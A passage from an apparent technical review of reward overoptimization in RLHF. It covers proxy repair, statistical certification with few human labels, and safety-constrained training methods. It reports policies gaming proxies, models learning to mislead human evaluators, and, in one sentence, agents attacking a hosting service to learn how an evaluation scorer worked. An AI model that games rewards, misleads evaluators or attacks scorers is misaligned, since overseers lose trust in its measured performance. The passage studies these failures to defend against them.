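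Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the true reward because the team could not get physicians to review thousands of notes. It scored eight notes from either the reference policy or the envelope. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the proxy's scoring instructions to fix the disagreements it found. The team repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Labelled notes came from | Training updates | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original proxy reward |
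|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Reference policy | 32 | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.839 |
| Envelope | 32 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.831 |
| Reference policy | 128 | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Envelope | 128 | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

After 128 updates, the envelope's advantage in quality was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Both kinds of label led to instructions that warned against unsupported claims. But the instructions based on envelope notes gave invented vital signs the lowest possible score, while those based on reference notes only capped or reduced the score.

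The envelope prevented damage, but the experiment doesn't show that it improved the notes, since 0.658 is well within the margin of error of the untrained model's 0.651. There was also no difference between the two sources of labels after 32 updates, so a developer who stopped there would have done as well with ordinary labels, but would have needed more true labels to know when to stop.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. When the team repeated the training with the same eight notes and instructions but two new random seeds, the advantage after 64 updates was 0.011 in one run and 0.070 in the other. An earlier version with older models and a single seed had the same pattern. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 17% with reference labels and fell to 0.2% with envelope labels.

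### Four draws per question

In the second, simpler experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the team could calculate the trained policy exactly. The proxy was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each label replaced the proxy reward with the true reward for one answer to one question.

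The team used four sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for the smallest and largest sets at an optimization pressure of 4. Both sets had a little over four draws per question.

| | 15 questions, 64 draws | 58 questions, 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Trained on the unrepaired proxy | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Repaired with reference labels | 36.1 | 33.5 |
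| Repaired with envelope labels | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Across all four sets and a second, smaller judge, the error was 1.7 to 2.7% with envelope labels and 33 to 41% with reference labels.

A short calculation nearly reproduces the result for the smallest set. Sampling from the envelope gives the wrong answer about half the time, so four draws all miss it with probability 0.5⁴, or 6%. Sampling from the reference policy gives the wrong answer 4% of the time, so four draws all miss it with probability of about 85%. If the error on a question stays at 41.6% whenever all four draws miss the wrong answer, the overall error is about 2.6% with the envelope and 35% with the reference policy.

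The experiment shows clearly that it matters which outputs are labelled, but the same calculation explains why it doesn't show that a few labels are enough. Each question has only two answers, and the proxy doesn't improve on a question until the wrong answer is labelled. A label on one question doesn't help with any other, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of questions. At four labels per question, a developer training on a million prompts would need four million labels, which is far too many.

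### Is the envelope needed?

A simpler option is to label answers from the policy trained against the proxy, without favouring the rare ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested this, and it did nearly as well as the envelope. With 256 draws on the largest set of trivia questions, the error was 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the envelope. On the clinical notes after 64 updates, quality was slightly higher than with the envelope (0.680 against 0.666), although that difference could be chance. Of the 24 notes each method picked, 17 were the same, because the team had set the envelope to accept about 80% of the trained policy's answers.

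The envelope was clearly better only in a simulation where the proxy overrated four bad answers by different amounts. The trained policy nearly always gave the most overrated answer, so labeling its outputs corrected that error and missed the other three. After 64 labels, this method had left most of the regret, while the envelope had removed almost all of it. A developer could get some of the same benefit by repeating the process, since correcting the most overrated answer lets the next policy reveal the second most overrated, but each repetition takes another training run.

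So most of the benefit comes from labelling what optimization produces instead of what the reference policy produces. A developer who checks the true reward during training already collects such labels and can use some to repair the proxy. But the repaired proxy scores answers differently, so its proxy point moves and the old threshold no longer applies. Finding the new threshold takes fresh labels on the new policy's own answers, because envelope samples contain too many rare answers for their average to represent the policy. This can easily take more labels than the repair. In the clinical experiment, the team repaired each proxy with eight scored notes and used 64 to measure each policy trained on it.

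## What can a small set of true labels certify?

In the clinical-notes experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues measured each trained policy on 64 notes. For scores between 0 and 1, 64 notes are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence only that a policy's true average is no more than about 0.15 below its measured average. A policy that measured 0.66 could have a true average of about 0.51.

To give a guarantee of this kind, the developer only needs to show that a policy is good enough to deploy, and doesn't need to find the threshold where the true reward peaks. Suppose the developer in the three-answer example requires an average true reward of at least 0.3. The policies at optimization pressures 1.6 and 2 have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.47, so both are acceptable, although only one is near the proxy point. If the requirement were 0.6, even the policy at the proxy point would fail.

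### Three bounds

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, works for independent scores with known limits, whatever their distribution. If scores lie between a and b, then after n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ measured average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For true rewards between −1 and 1, b − a is 2, so a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 4 × ln 20 / (2 × 0.1²), or about 600 labels. With 600 labels, a policy passes the requirement of 0.3 if its measured average is at least 0.4. The policies at pressures 1.6 and 2 would nearly always pass, and the policy at pressure 3, with a true reward of 0.17, almost never would.

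The inequality is cautious because it holds even in the most variable case, where half of the answers score −1 and half score 1. For the policy at pressure 1.6, a normal approximation gives the same margin with about 125 labels. But that approximation is least reliable when rare answers are very bad, and those are often the answers a developer most wants to guard against.

A developer who checks ten checkpoints could be wrong about any of them. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error (the *union bound*). Allowing each check a 0.5% chance of error therefore keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of labels per check to 4 × ln 200 / 0.02, or about 1,060, for a total of about 10,600.

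Rare failures barely change the average true reward. If 1% of answers change from excellent to disastrous, the average falls by only 0.02. To put an upper bound on the failure rate, the developer can label each sampled answer as a failure or not. If the rate were 1% or more, the chance of n checks without a failure would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 checks without a failure put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the developer plans to allow one failure, the test needs 473 checks, and if two, it needs 628.

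Good policies can fail this test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes all 299 checks only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time.

### Why the same labels cannot choose and certify

Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds, none of which gives an acceptable policy, and each policy has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of certifying at least one unacceptable policy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this formula and points out that the chance approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

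Testing the winner again with fresh labels corrects this, as in the threshold search. The developer can also reuse the original labels if the test corrects for the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, the union bound raises the number of labels from 600 to about 1,200 per candidate. This correction is valid only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the labels, so the developer can't reuse labels that also trained or repaired the proxy.

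Labels from a threshold search also apply to the wrong policies, because the developer usually trains the final policy after the search, and that policy can keep changing even once it reaches its target. The developer therefore has to freeze the final policy and label the answers it produces.

### Looking after every label

In the calculations so far, the number of labels is fixed in advance. If the developer instead keeps adding labels until a policy passes, each extra test raises the chance of a false certificate. *Anytime-valid* methods avoid this. One of them, a *confidence sequence*, gives an interval after each label, and with the stated probability, all the intervals contain the true average. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval is valid whenever the developer stops.

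Anytime-valid tests often work by betting. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that each answer will pass, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. With a moderate stake, a pass multiplies the money by 1.005 and a failure multiplies it by 0.505. If the rate is 1% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. As soon as it reaches 20, the developer can stop checking and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

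With the moderate stake, reaching 20 takes 601 checks if none fail and about 740 if one does. Betting everything each time reaches 20 after 299 passes, the same number as the fixed test, but a single failure loses all the money, so the betting cannot continue.

Researchers are now combining these tests with automatic judges to save human labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses one to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it unchanged within a tolerance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) sends a random selection of cases to people, within a long-run budget. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling stops once the interval for a failure rate lies entirely on one side of the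 limit, so the test can reject as well as certify. (The interval printed there is slightly too narrow to hold for every sample size.)

This allows repeated looks at one frozen policy. If training continues between looks, the pooled labels come from a mixture of old and new policies, so each new checkpoint needs its own test. The developer still has to divide the permitted error among the checkpoints.

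### Training with a test at the end

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed making such a test part of the learning algorithm. An algorithm a that receives data D and returns the solution a(D) must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The probability is over the data, so if many developers ran the algorithm on separate datasets, at most a fraction δ of them should expect an unacceptable result.

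The Seldonian algorithm was tested in a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised that outcome. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness under a limit on average harm. Its method, HC-RLHF, has four steps.

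1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first set under a deliberately strict limit: average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ.
3. Have the candidate answer the prompts in the second set, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on the average cost using Student's t distribution.
4. Return the candidate if this bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

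(The printed pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of τ, which matches the theorem only when τ is zero.)

The strict limit in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass. K has one part for the noise in each training batch, which the team multiplied by 4, and another for the margin in the safety test, which they multiplied by 2. If a batch holds 128 answers, as their settings suggest, K is about 0.5. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 10%, the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so the margin used in training is more than twenty times as large as the test requires.

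A result of "No Solution Found" leaves the developer with the old model or with nothing to deploy. This outcome counts as safe in the proof, but it is safe in practice only if the developer's next step is safe.

In the main check of the guarantee, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of the 30 policies was unsafe. If the runs were independent, this puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the 10% that the method allows. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the runs show that the strict training limit worked but not whether the test catches unsafe policies.

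A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits the team tried, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met the first three but missed −9 and −12. The team ran each method only once per limit.

### A guarantee about the cost model

In the safety test, a learned cost model rather than people scores all 4,000 answers, and the large held-out evaluations use the same criterion. People contributed only the preferences that trained the cost model. The certificate therefore means that the cost model's average score is probably below the limit. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, the certificate can be correct even though people would find the policy unacceptable. The policy can also overoptimize the cost model, as it can any proxy.

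Even the limit of zero has no fixed meaning. The team trained the cost model with the Bradley–Terry method, which predicts people's choices from the difference between two answers' scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *LatentCP-DPO* that adding the same amount to every score leaves these predictions unchanged. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human choices equally well but could make a passing policy fail. HC-RLHF omits the extra training terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

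A little evidence comes from outside the cost model. The team used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers to 100 new prompts. For the Llama model, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

The statistics would work just as well with human scores. If people labelled each answer as harmful or not, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 460 labels to bound the rate of harmful answers within five percentage points at 90% confidence. The guarantee would then be about human judgement, to the extent that the labels are reliable.

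Other guarantees depend on how accurate a learned model is. Liu and colleagues construct sets meant to contain the true difference in reward between answers. The chance that a set misses the true difference is at most α × (1 + Δ/γ), where Δ measures how wrong the assumed model of human preferences is and γ is a setting smaller than α. With α at 10% and γ at 5%, a model error of 5% doubles this limit from 10% to 20%.

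### Staying near a policy known to be safe

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that already meets the limit and use labels on its answers to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. *Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a rule's error rate without assuming a particular distribution. The new policy's probabilities are capped at β times the safe policy's, then rescaled:

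capped probability ∝ min( new probability, β × safe probability )

With a very small β this is the safe policy, and with a very large one it is the new policy. The procedure tries values of β in increasing order. For each, it gives every labelled answer a weight w, equal to its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one, and calculates

estimated loss = (Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × worst possible loss) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

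The terms with w_max represent the next, unseen answer in the worst case, where it is as bad as possible and has the largest weight. The search stops when the estimate exceeds the permitted loss α, and keeps the previous β.

The reference policy in the three-answer example can serve as the safe policy, and the policy at pressure 3 as the new one. An answer of C counts as a loss of 1, α is 5%, and the developer labels 100 answers from the reference policy.

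| Labels | Largest β allowed | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No C among the 100 | 3.3 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.80 |
| One C among the 100 | 0.74 | 23% | 74% | 3% | 0.72 |
| New policy without a cap | – | 7% | 55% | 38% | 0.17 |

In the first row, the developer has never seen a C, but the allowance for the next answer still stops the policy from making C common. Both capped policies do better than the 0.50 achievable with a cap on the average proxy reward. Training made C 38 times as likely and B only twice as likely, so a cap on the ratio mostly affects C. If the good answer had been as rare as C at the start, the cap would have limited it too.

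Prinster and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and B,

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much β would typically change, relative to its size, if one label were replaced. The second term is small only when single labels rarely matter much. In the example, one C moves β from 3.3 to 0.74, so with 100 labels the developer could not take a small ε for granted.

The proof also requires that the safe policy is as safe as assumed, the distribution of prompts stays the same, and the weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to calculate, so the team approximated them and estimated w_max from a sample of answers, which might not include the answer with the largest weight.

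In an experiment on designing sequences of 32 symbols, a small language model proposed changes to the current sequence, and some proposals broke the rules of the task. Without control, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. Conformal policy control limited that share, and limits above 60% slightly improved the final designs because the search wasted fewer trials. Conformal policy control also met a 20% limit when choosing training examples for three prediction tasks. In a test on medical answers, a related method filtered out doubtful claims without changing the policy, and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. A program checked every rule in the sequence experiment, so that experiment doesn't show how the method performs on a chatbot with a few hundred human labels.

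### Testing thresholds in order

A developer who wants to certify one of several settings can avoid dividing the allowed error rate, δ, among them. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each setting as unacceptable until the labels show otherwise. In its *fixed-sequence* version, the developer orders the settings before seeing any labels, tests each in turn at the full rate δ, and stops at the first that fails. An unacceptable setting can be certified only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many settings there are.

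For thresholds on a proxy reward, this would reduce the labels needed for each of ten policies from 1,060 to 600. In the three-answer example, with a required true reward of 0.3, testing thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and so on would usually certify all of them up to 1.0 and stop soon afterwards. The certified range includes the proxy point, 0.81, but the test does not identify it. Taking the highest certified threshold would give a true reward of about 0.45 instead of 0.50.

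The order in which the developer tests thresholds affects which ones can be certified. Starting at the reference policy's average of 0.31 would end the test almost at once, because the true reward there is only 0.28. All later thresholds, including the best one, would then go uncertified.

### When the honest answer is no certificate

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied what such methods can certify with few labels. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems. A *verifier* scored each solution, for example from the model's confidence or internal activations, and the system accepted solutions that scored above a threshold. This threshold applied to each solution separately, not to an average. Balaji aimed to certify, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted solutions was below a limit. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration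 problems.

Certifying an error rate of at most 10% while allowing for 20 possible thresholds requires at least 51 accepted solutions, even if all of them are correct. For a 5% limit, the minimum is 104, which is more than the whole calibration set for four of the seven models. If one threshold were fixed in advance, 22 accepted solutions, all correct, would be enough for the 10% limit.

The standard method divides the permitted error among the thresholds. With a limit 25% below each model's ordinary error rate, it issued a certificate in 10% of trials on average and accepted 5% of solutions. Balaji's version of fixed-sequence testing starts at a threshold that accepts enough solutions for the test to pass. It issued certificates in 28% of trials and accepted 16% of solutions, so most trials still produced no certificate.

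Issuing few certificates can make a method look more reliable than it is. The 90% guarantee counts every trial without a certificate as a success. If a method issues certificates 5% of the time, all of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. In general, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as

δ / (probability of issuing a certificate)

In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard method issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In another, with a better verifier and more labels, it issued one in 56% of trials, and only 0.3% of the certificates were wrong. The wrong certificates were usually not far off, with a typical excess of 4 to 12% of the limit in most of the simulations.

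Before collecting labels, a developer should therefore estimate how often the planned test would issue a certificate. If certificates would be rare, the developer needs more labels, a looser limit or a better verifier. In the simulations, with a verifier that ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 76% of the time, it took about 200 problems to issue certificates in most trials and about 500 to accept half of the solutions. With a verifier that did so 66% of the time, even 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half.

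### What the guarantees leave open

| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee | When labels run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, one frozen policy | Average true reward | High probability | The margin is too wide to certify |
| HC-RLHF | Average score from a cost model | High probability, if sample averages are close to normal | "No Solution Found" |
| Conformal policy control | Average loss | On average over sets of labels | The policy stays near the safe one |
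| Fixed-sequence testing | Risk of each certified setting | High probability | No certificate |

An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee allow different failures. Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 5%. An average guarantee allows one set of labels in ten to produce a policy that gives harmful answers half the time, provided the other nine produce harmless policies. A 90% guarantee allows one set in ten to produce a policy that always gives harmful answers, but the policies from the other nine must stay within the 5% limit. A developer who will train and deploy one policy may prefer a high-probability guarantee with a failure probability δ much smaller than 10%, although that takes more labels.

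None of the four methods covers a change in what users ask. Conformal policy control uses the known probabilities of answers under the safe policy and the new policy to adjust for the difference between them. But it assumes the prompts stay the same. Balaji tested certificates from the mathematics problems on other tasks. The error rate exceeded its limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

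More optimization also undermines a certificate. When Balaji used the verifier to pick the best of 32 solutions, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit in three of the four model-verifier pairs studied most closely. Calibrating on solutions picked the same way restored the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions in three of the four pairs. A developer who resumes training after certifying a policy has to certify the new policy with new labels, and may not have enough of them.

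## How can a policy respect the limit and still get worse?

In the three-answer example, many different policies have an average proxy reward of exactly 0.81. Here are three of them.

| Policy | A (curt) | B (good) | C (wrong) | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the reference policy | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| A and C only | 0.595 | 0 | 0.405 | 1.40 | −0.405 |
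| A and B only | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

All three policies meet the target. Training that minimises the KL divergence leads to the one in the top row, because making C forty times as common would greatly increase the divergence. That policy is better than the worst of the three, though not as good as the one in the bottom row.

This works only because the reference policy rarely gives C. If C started at 29% and B at 1%, instead of the reverse, the closest policy with an average of 0.81 would give C 40% of the time. Its true reward would be −0.39, down from −0.28 before training. As Wahi points out, a small change in a policy can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to the starting point.

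The KL objective also fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because a few extremely high scores can then raise the average proxy reward to its target with almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that the same failure can happen when optimization instead keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the *Rényi divergence*, which grows faster when a policy makes a rare answer much more likely. In the earlier example, the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², and a policy could raise the average with a smaller KL divergence by using more extreme scores. The Rényi divergence of order 2 removes this advantage, since it is about 0.22 for a rise of 1 whether the policy uses answers that score above 1,000 or above a million. The paper proves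 that a limit on the Rényi divergence stops the proxy reward from growing without bound, but it assumes tails that shrink faster than the 1/x² in this example. Even if the proxy reward is bounded, the true reward may not improve.

### Prompts that average out

Suppose training leaves half of the questions at the reference policy, where the proxy reward averages 0.31, and pushes the other half to pressure 3, where it averages 1.32. The proxy reward averages 0.81 overall, but the true reward is 0.22 instead of 0.50.

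Minimising the KL divergence prevents this split if the questions are all alike, but it may not if they differ, because every question shares one multiplier. The policy is under twice the effective pressure on questions where the reward model's scores are twice as spread out.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for limits on harm and calls it "safety compensation". If one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. One experiment started with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not fix this.

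Their remedy, RePO, penalises the average of max(cost, 0), so very safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones. In the two-answer case this average is 2.5, so the penalty still applies. The penalty's weight can only rise during training, so the team set a maximum for it.

| Starting model | Method | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% |
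| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91% | 69% |

RePO did better under both judges, but the two judges gave very different figures for how safe the answers are. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which were mostly different in the two tests. Part may come from overoptimization, because RePO trained against the same cost model that produced the higher figures.

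A developer can't apply a threshold meant for an average to every answer. If no answer in the example could score above 0.81, the policy could only give A. A limit of 1 per answer would exclude C but let the policy give B every time, for a true reward of 1. So limits on single answers can do much better than a limit on the average, but the developer has to know where the proxy fails on each kind of question, which takes more labels. Pandit and colleagues limit the average because, they argue, enforcing the limit on every answer would make training brittle, with the worst violation dominating training.

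*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average score over the worst fraction of answers to each prompt, called the *conditional value at risk*. The score is the proxy reward minus a weighted log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. This can't protect against C. Under the exponential tilt, every answer has the same score, so the worst tenth has the same average as the whole. No policy can have a higher average over all answers, so the tilt maximises both the overall average and the average over the worst answers. Any benefit must come from training that falls short of the optimum. Without the log ratio, the curt answers would rank as the worst, because C has the highest proxy reward.

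Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of harm costs. They sort the costs of each policy's answers from lowest to highest and compare the two lists position by position. The new policy's cost reductions, averaged over all positions, must be at least 10, but positions where its costs are higher count as zero. A policy that lowers the lower half of its costs by 20 and raises the upper half by 20 would therefore pass, even though its average cost is unchanged and its highest costs have risen. The guarantee also requires that costs not rise at any position, a condition that Chittepu and colleagues say typically comes close to holding as training converges.

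Developers can also give more weight to the answers with the highest cost scores, but in tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the results depended on the weighting. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 97% for a version that counts only the highest-cost answers, 92% for equal weighting, and 88% for a version focused on a single position in the cost ranking. On hostile prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged the version that counts only the highest-cost answers less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%.

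### When the proxy point moves

A change in what users ask can move the proxy point. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.81, and users then start asking harder questions. On these questions, the reference policy gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Training to 0.81 on them raises C to 27% and lowers the true reward from 0.10 to about 0.

The average proxy reward stays exactly on target throughout, so nothing in the training loop shows the problem. For these questions, the proxy point is below the untrained policy's average of 0.40, so any increase in proxy reward does harm. With the same error rates as before, the covariance test would need only about 27 true labels on the trained policy's answers.

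The reward model also becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the early policy's answers stops being the best available fit once the policy changes, even with unlimited training data. This happens because a reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere will match it best on the answers it sees most. Suppose a reward model can only learn a straight line from answer length, and answers A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 2. The line rises by 0.78 per unit of length when fitted to the reference policy's answers, but falls by 0.38 when fitted to the answers at pressure 2.

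Developers usually respond by collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions each round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

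Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, which supports restarting from a saved checkpoint after a threshold turns out to be too high.

Wolf and colleagues did not cap the proxy. A developer who did would need to find a new threshold in every round.

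### Qualities that no proxy measures

Wang and colleagues describe a proxy as a compressed version of what people want. Compression gives the same score to different behaviour. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks, in which case no threshold on the score can separate them.

Suppose the good answer, B, has another version that looks just as good but cites invented sources. The reference policy gives the honest version 24% of the time and the fabricated one 5%, and both have a proxy reward of 1. At pressure 1.6, exact training roughly doubles both probabilities, so fabricated answers rise to about 10%. Real training may do worse. Wang and colleagues argue that policies drift towards such blind spots because high scores are easier to get there, and inventing a source is easier than finding one. A cap slows this drift, as it slows every change to the policy,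 but it doesn't favor the honest version.

Developers can add a proxy for the missing quality, with a floor, or a judge that rejects fabricated sources, but only after someone notices the problem. True-reward checks can reveal it if people judge the answer as a whole. If their instructions list only the qualities that the proxies already measure, the checks will have the same gaps. Repairs can also leave gaps in place. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers repeatedly update the policy and its evaluator together, the two may end up sharing blind spots.

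### When the judges are wrong

In practice, the true reward is a gold model, a formula or a person's judgement, and each of these can be wrong, although the discussion so far has treated it as correct by definition. Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of assuming it is always correct.

The errors may also grow during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made people approve of a model's outputs more often without necessarily making them more correct. After training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, and on question answering, more of them did so with complete confidence. The policies in that study are old, but stronger models could plausibly make wrong answers harder to spot. When the team trained on a more accurate reward, the model misled people far less often.

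Suppose judges mistake C for a good answer three times in four. They then give it an average score of 0.5 instead of −1.

| Threshold | Share of C | True reward as judged | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The judged reward peaks at 1.20, so a developer who searches carefully will settle there and make the policy worse. More labels would only help the developer locate the wrong peak more precisely. A certificate based on these judgements would be just as misleading.

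Thresholds put less optimization pressure on the judges' ratings than training on those ratings directly would. The ratings affect the policy only through one number per proxy, so training can't search for answers that fool these particular judges. But the reward model was usually trained on ratings from similar people, so an answer that exploits its errors may well fool the judges too.

Judges make fewer mistakes when they have more time, reference answers or a way to run the code. A developer can also send a random sample of accepted answers to experts to estimate how often the ordinary judges wrongly accepted an answer. The sample has to come from the current policy, because the judges may have made far fewer mistakes on the reference policy's answers.

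Automatic scorers may need to be secure as well as accurate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, their main motivation seemed to be learning how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

A developer who doesn't trust a threshold could instead plan for many possible true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. They train the policy that does best under the worst true reward with that correlation. For any such reward, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

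ρ × z − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − z²)

measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Here z is the rise in the average proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average, over reference answers, of (new probability / reference probability − 1)². Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to turn a rare answer into a common one. If the policy does something the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee at all.

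In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.80. Once the mean and variance are fixed, only two candidates for the true reward fit, the actual one and one that rates C as excellent. The policy that maximises the bound answers B 94% of the time and C 6%, and its true reward is 0.87. Any assumed ρ between 0 and about 0.98 gives the same policy. A language model has far more possible answers, so many more rewards would fit and the method would be more cautious.

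The method needs the correlation ρ instead of labels on the trained policy, and ρ is hard to know. A sample of a hundred labelled reference answers could easily include no C, and the estimated correlation would then be exactly 1. The penalty would vanish, and the trained policy would always answer C.

Liu and colleagues say that nobody has a principled way to choose ρ, the assumed correlation. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks. For any policy that scores above the reference on the proxy, the bound rises with ρ, so a better guarantee isn't evidence that the assumed correlation is right.

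The method was tested on simulated traffic, pandemic response, glucose control and tomato watering, and on RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. It was competitive on true reward with an earlier method that penalises √χ² alone. It also beat that method on worst-case reward, as expected, since it maximises worst-case reward directly. In a more informative test, the policies were evaluated without retraining on 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new method had a higher average and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

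Estimating the probability ratios was a weak point. The team trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound can take 16 times as much data. When they calculated worst-case rewards, they left out behaviour that the reference policy never showed and reported its frequency separately.

Robust optimization works well with a threshold. Holding the average proxy reward at θ fixes z, so the policy with the smallest χ² has the best bound for any ρ below 1. The developer no longer has to guess ρ and only has to replace the KL divergence with χ², which is equivalent to using the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the three-answer example, with the average proxy reward held at 0.81, the resulting policy gives B 72% of the time and C 5%, and its true reward is 0.67 instead of 0.50. The proxy point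 also moves from 0.80 to 1.06, so the developer would have to search for the threshold again. No published experiment appears to have tried this combination on a language model.

### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

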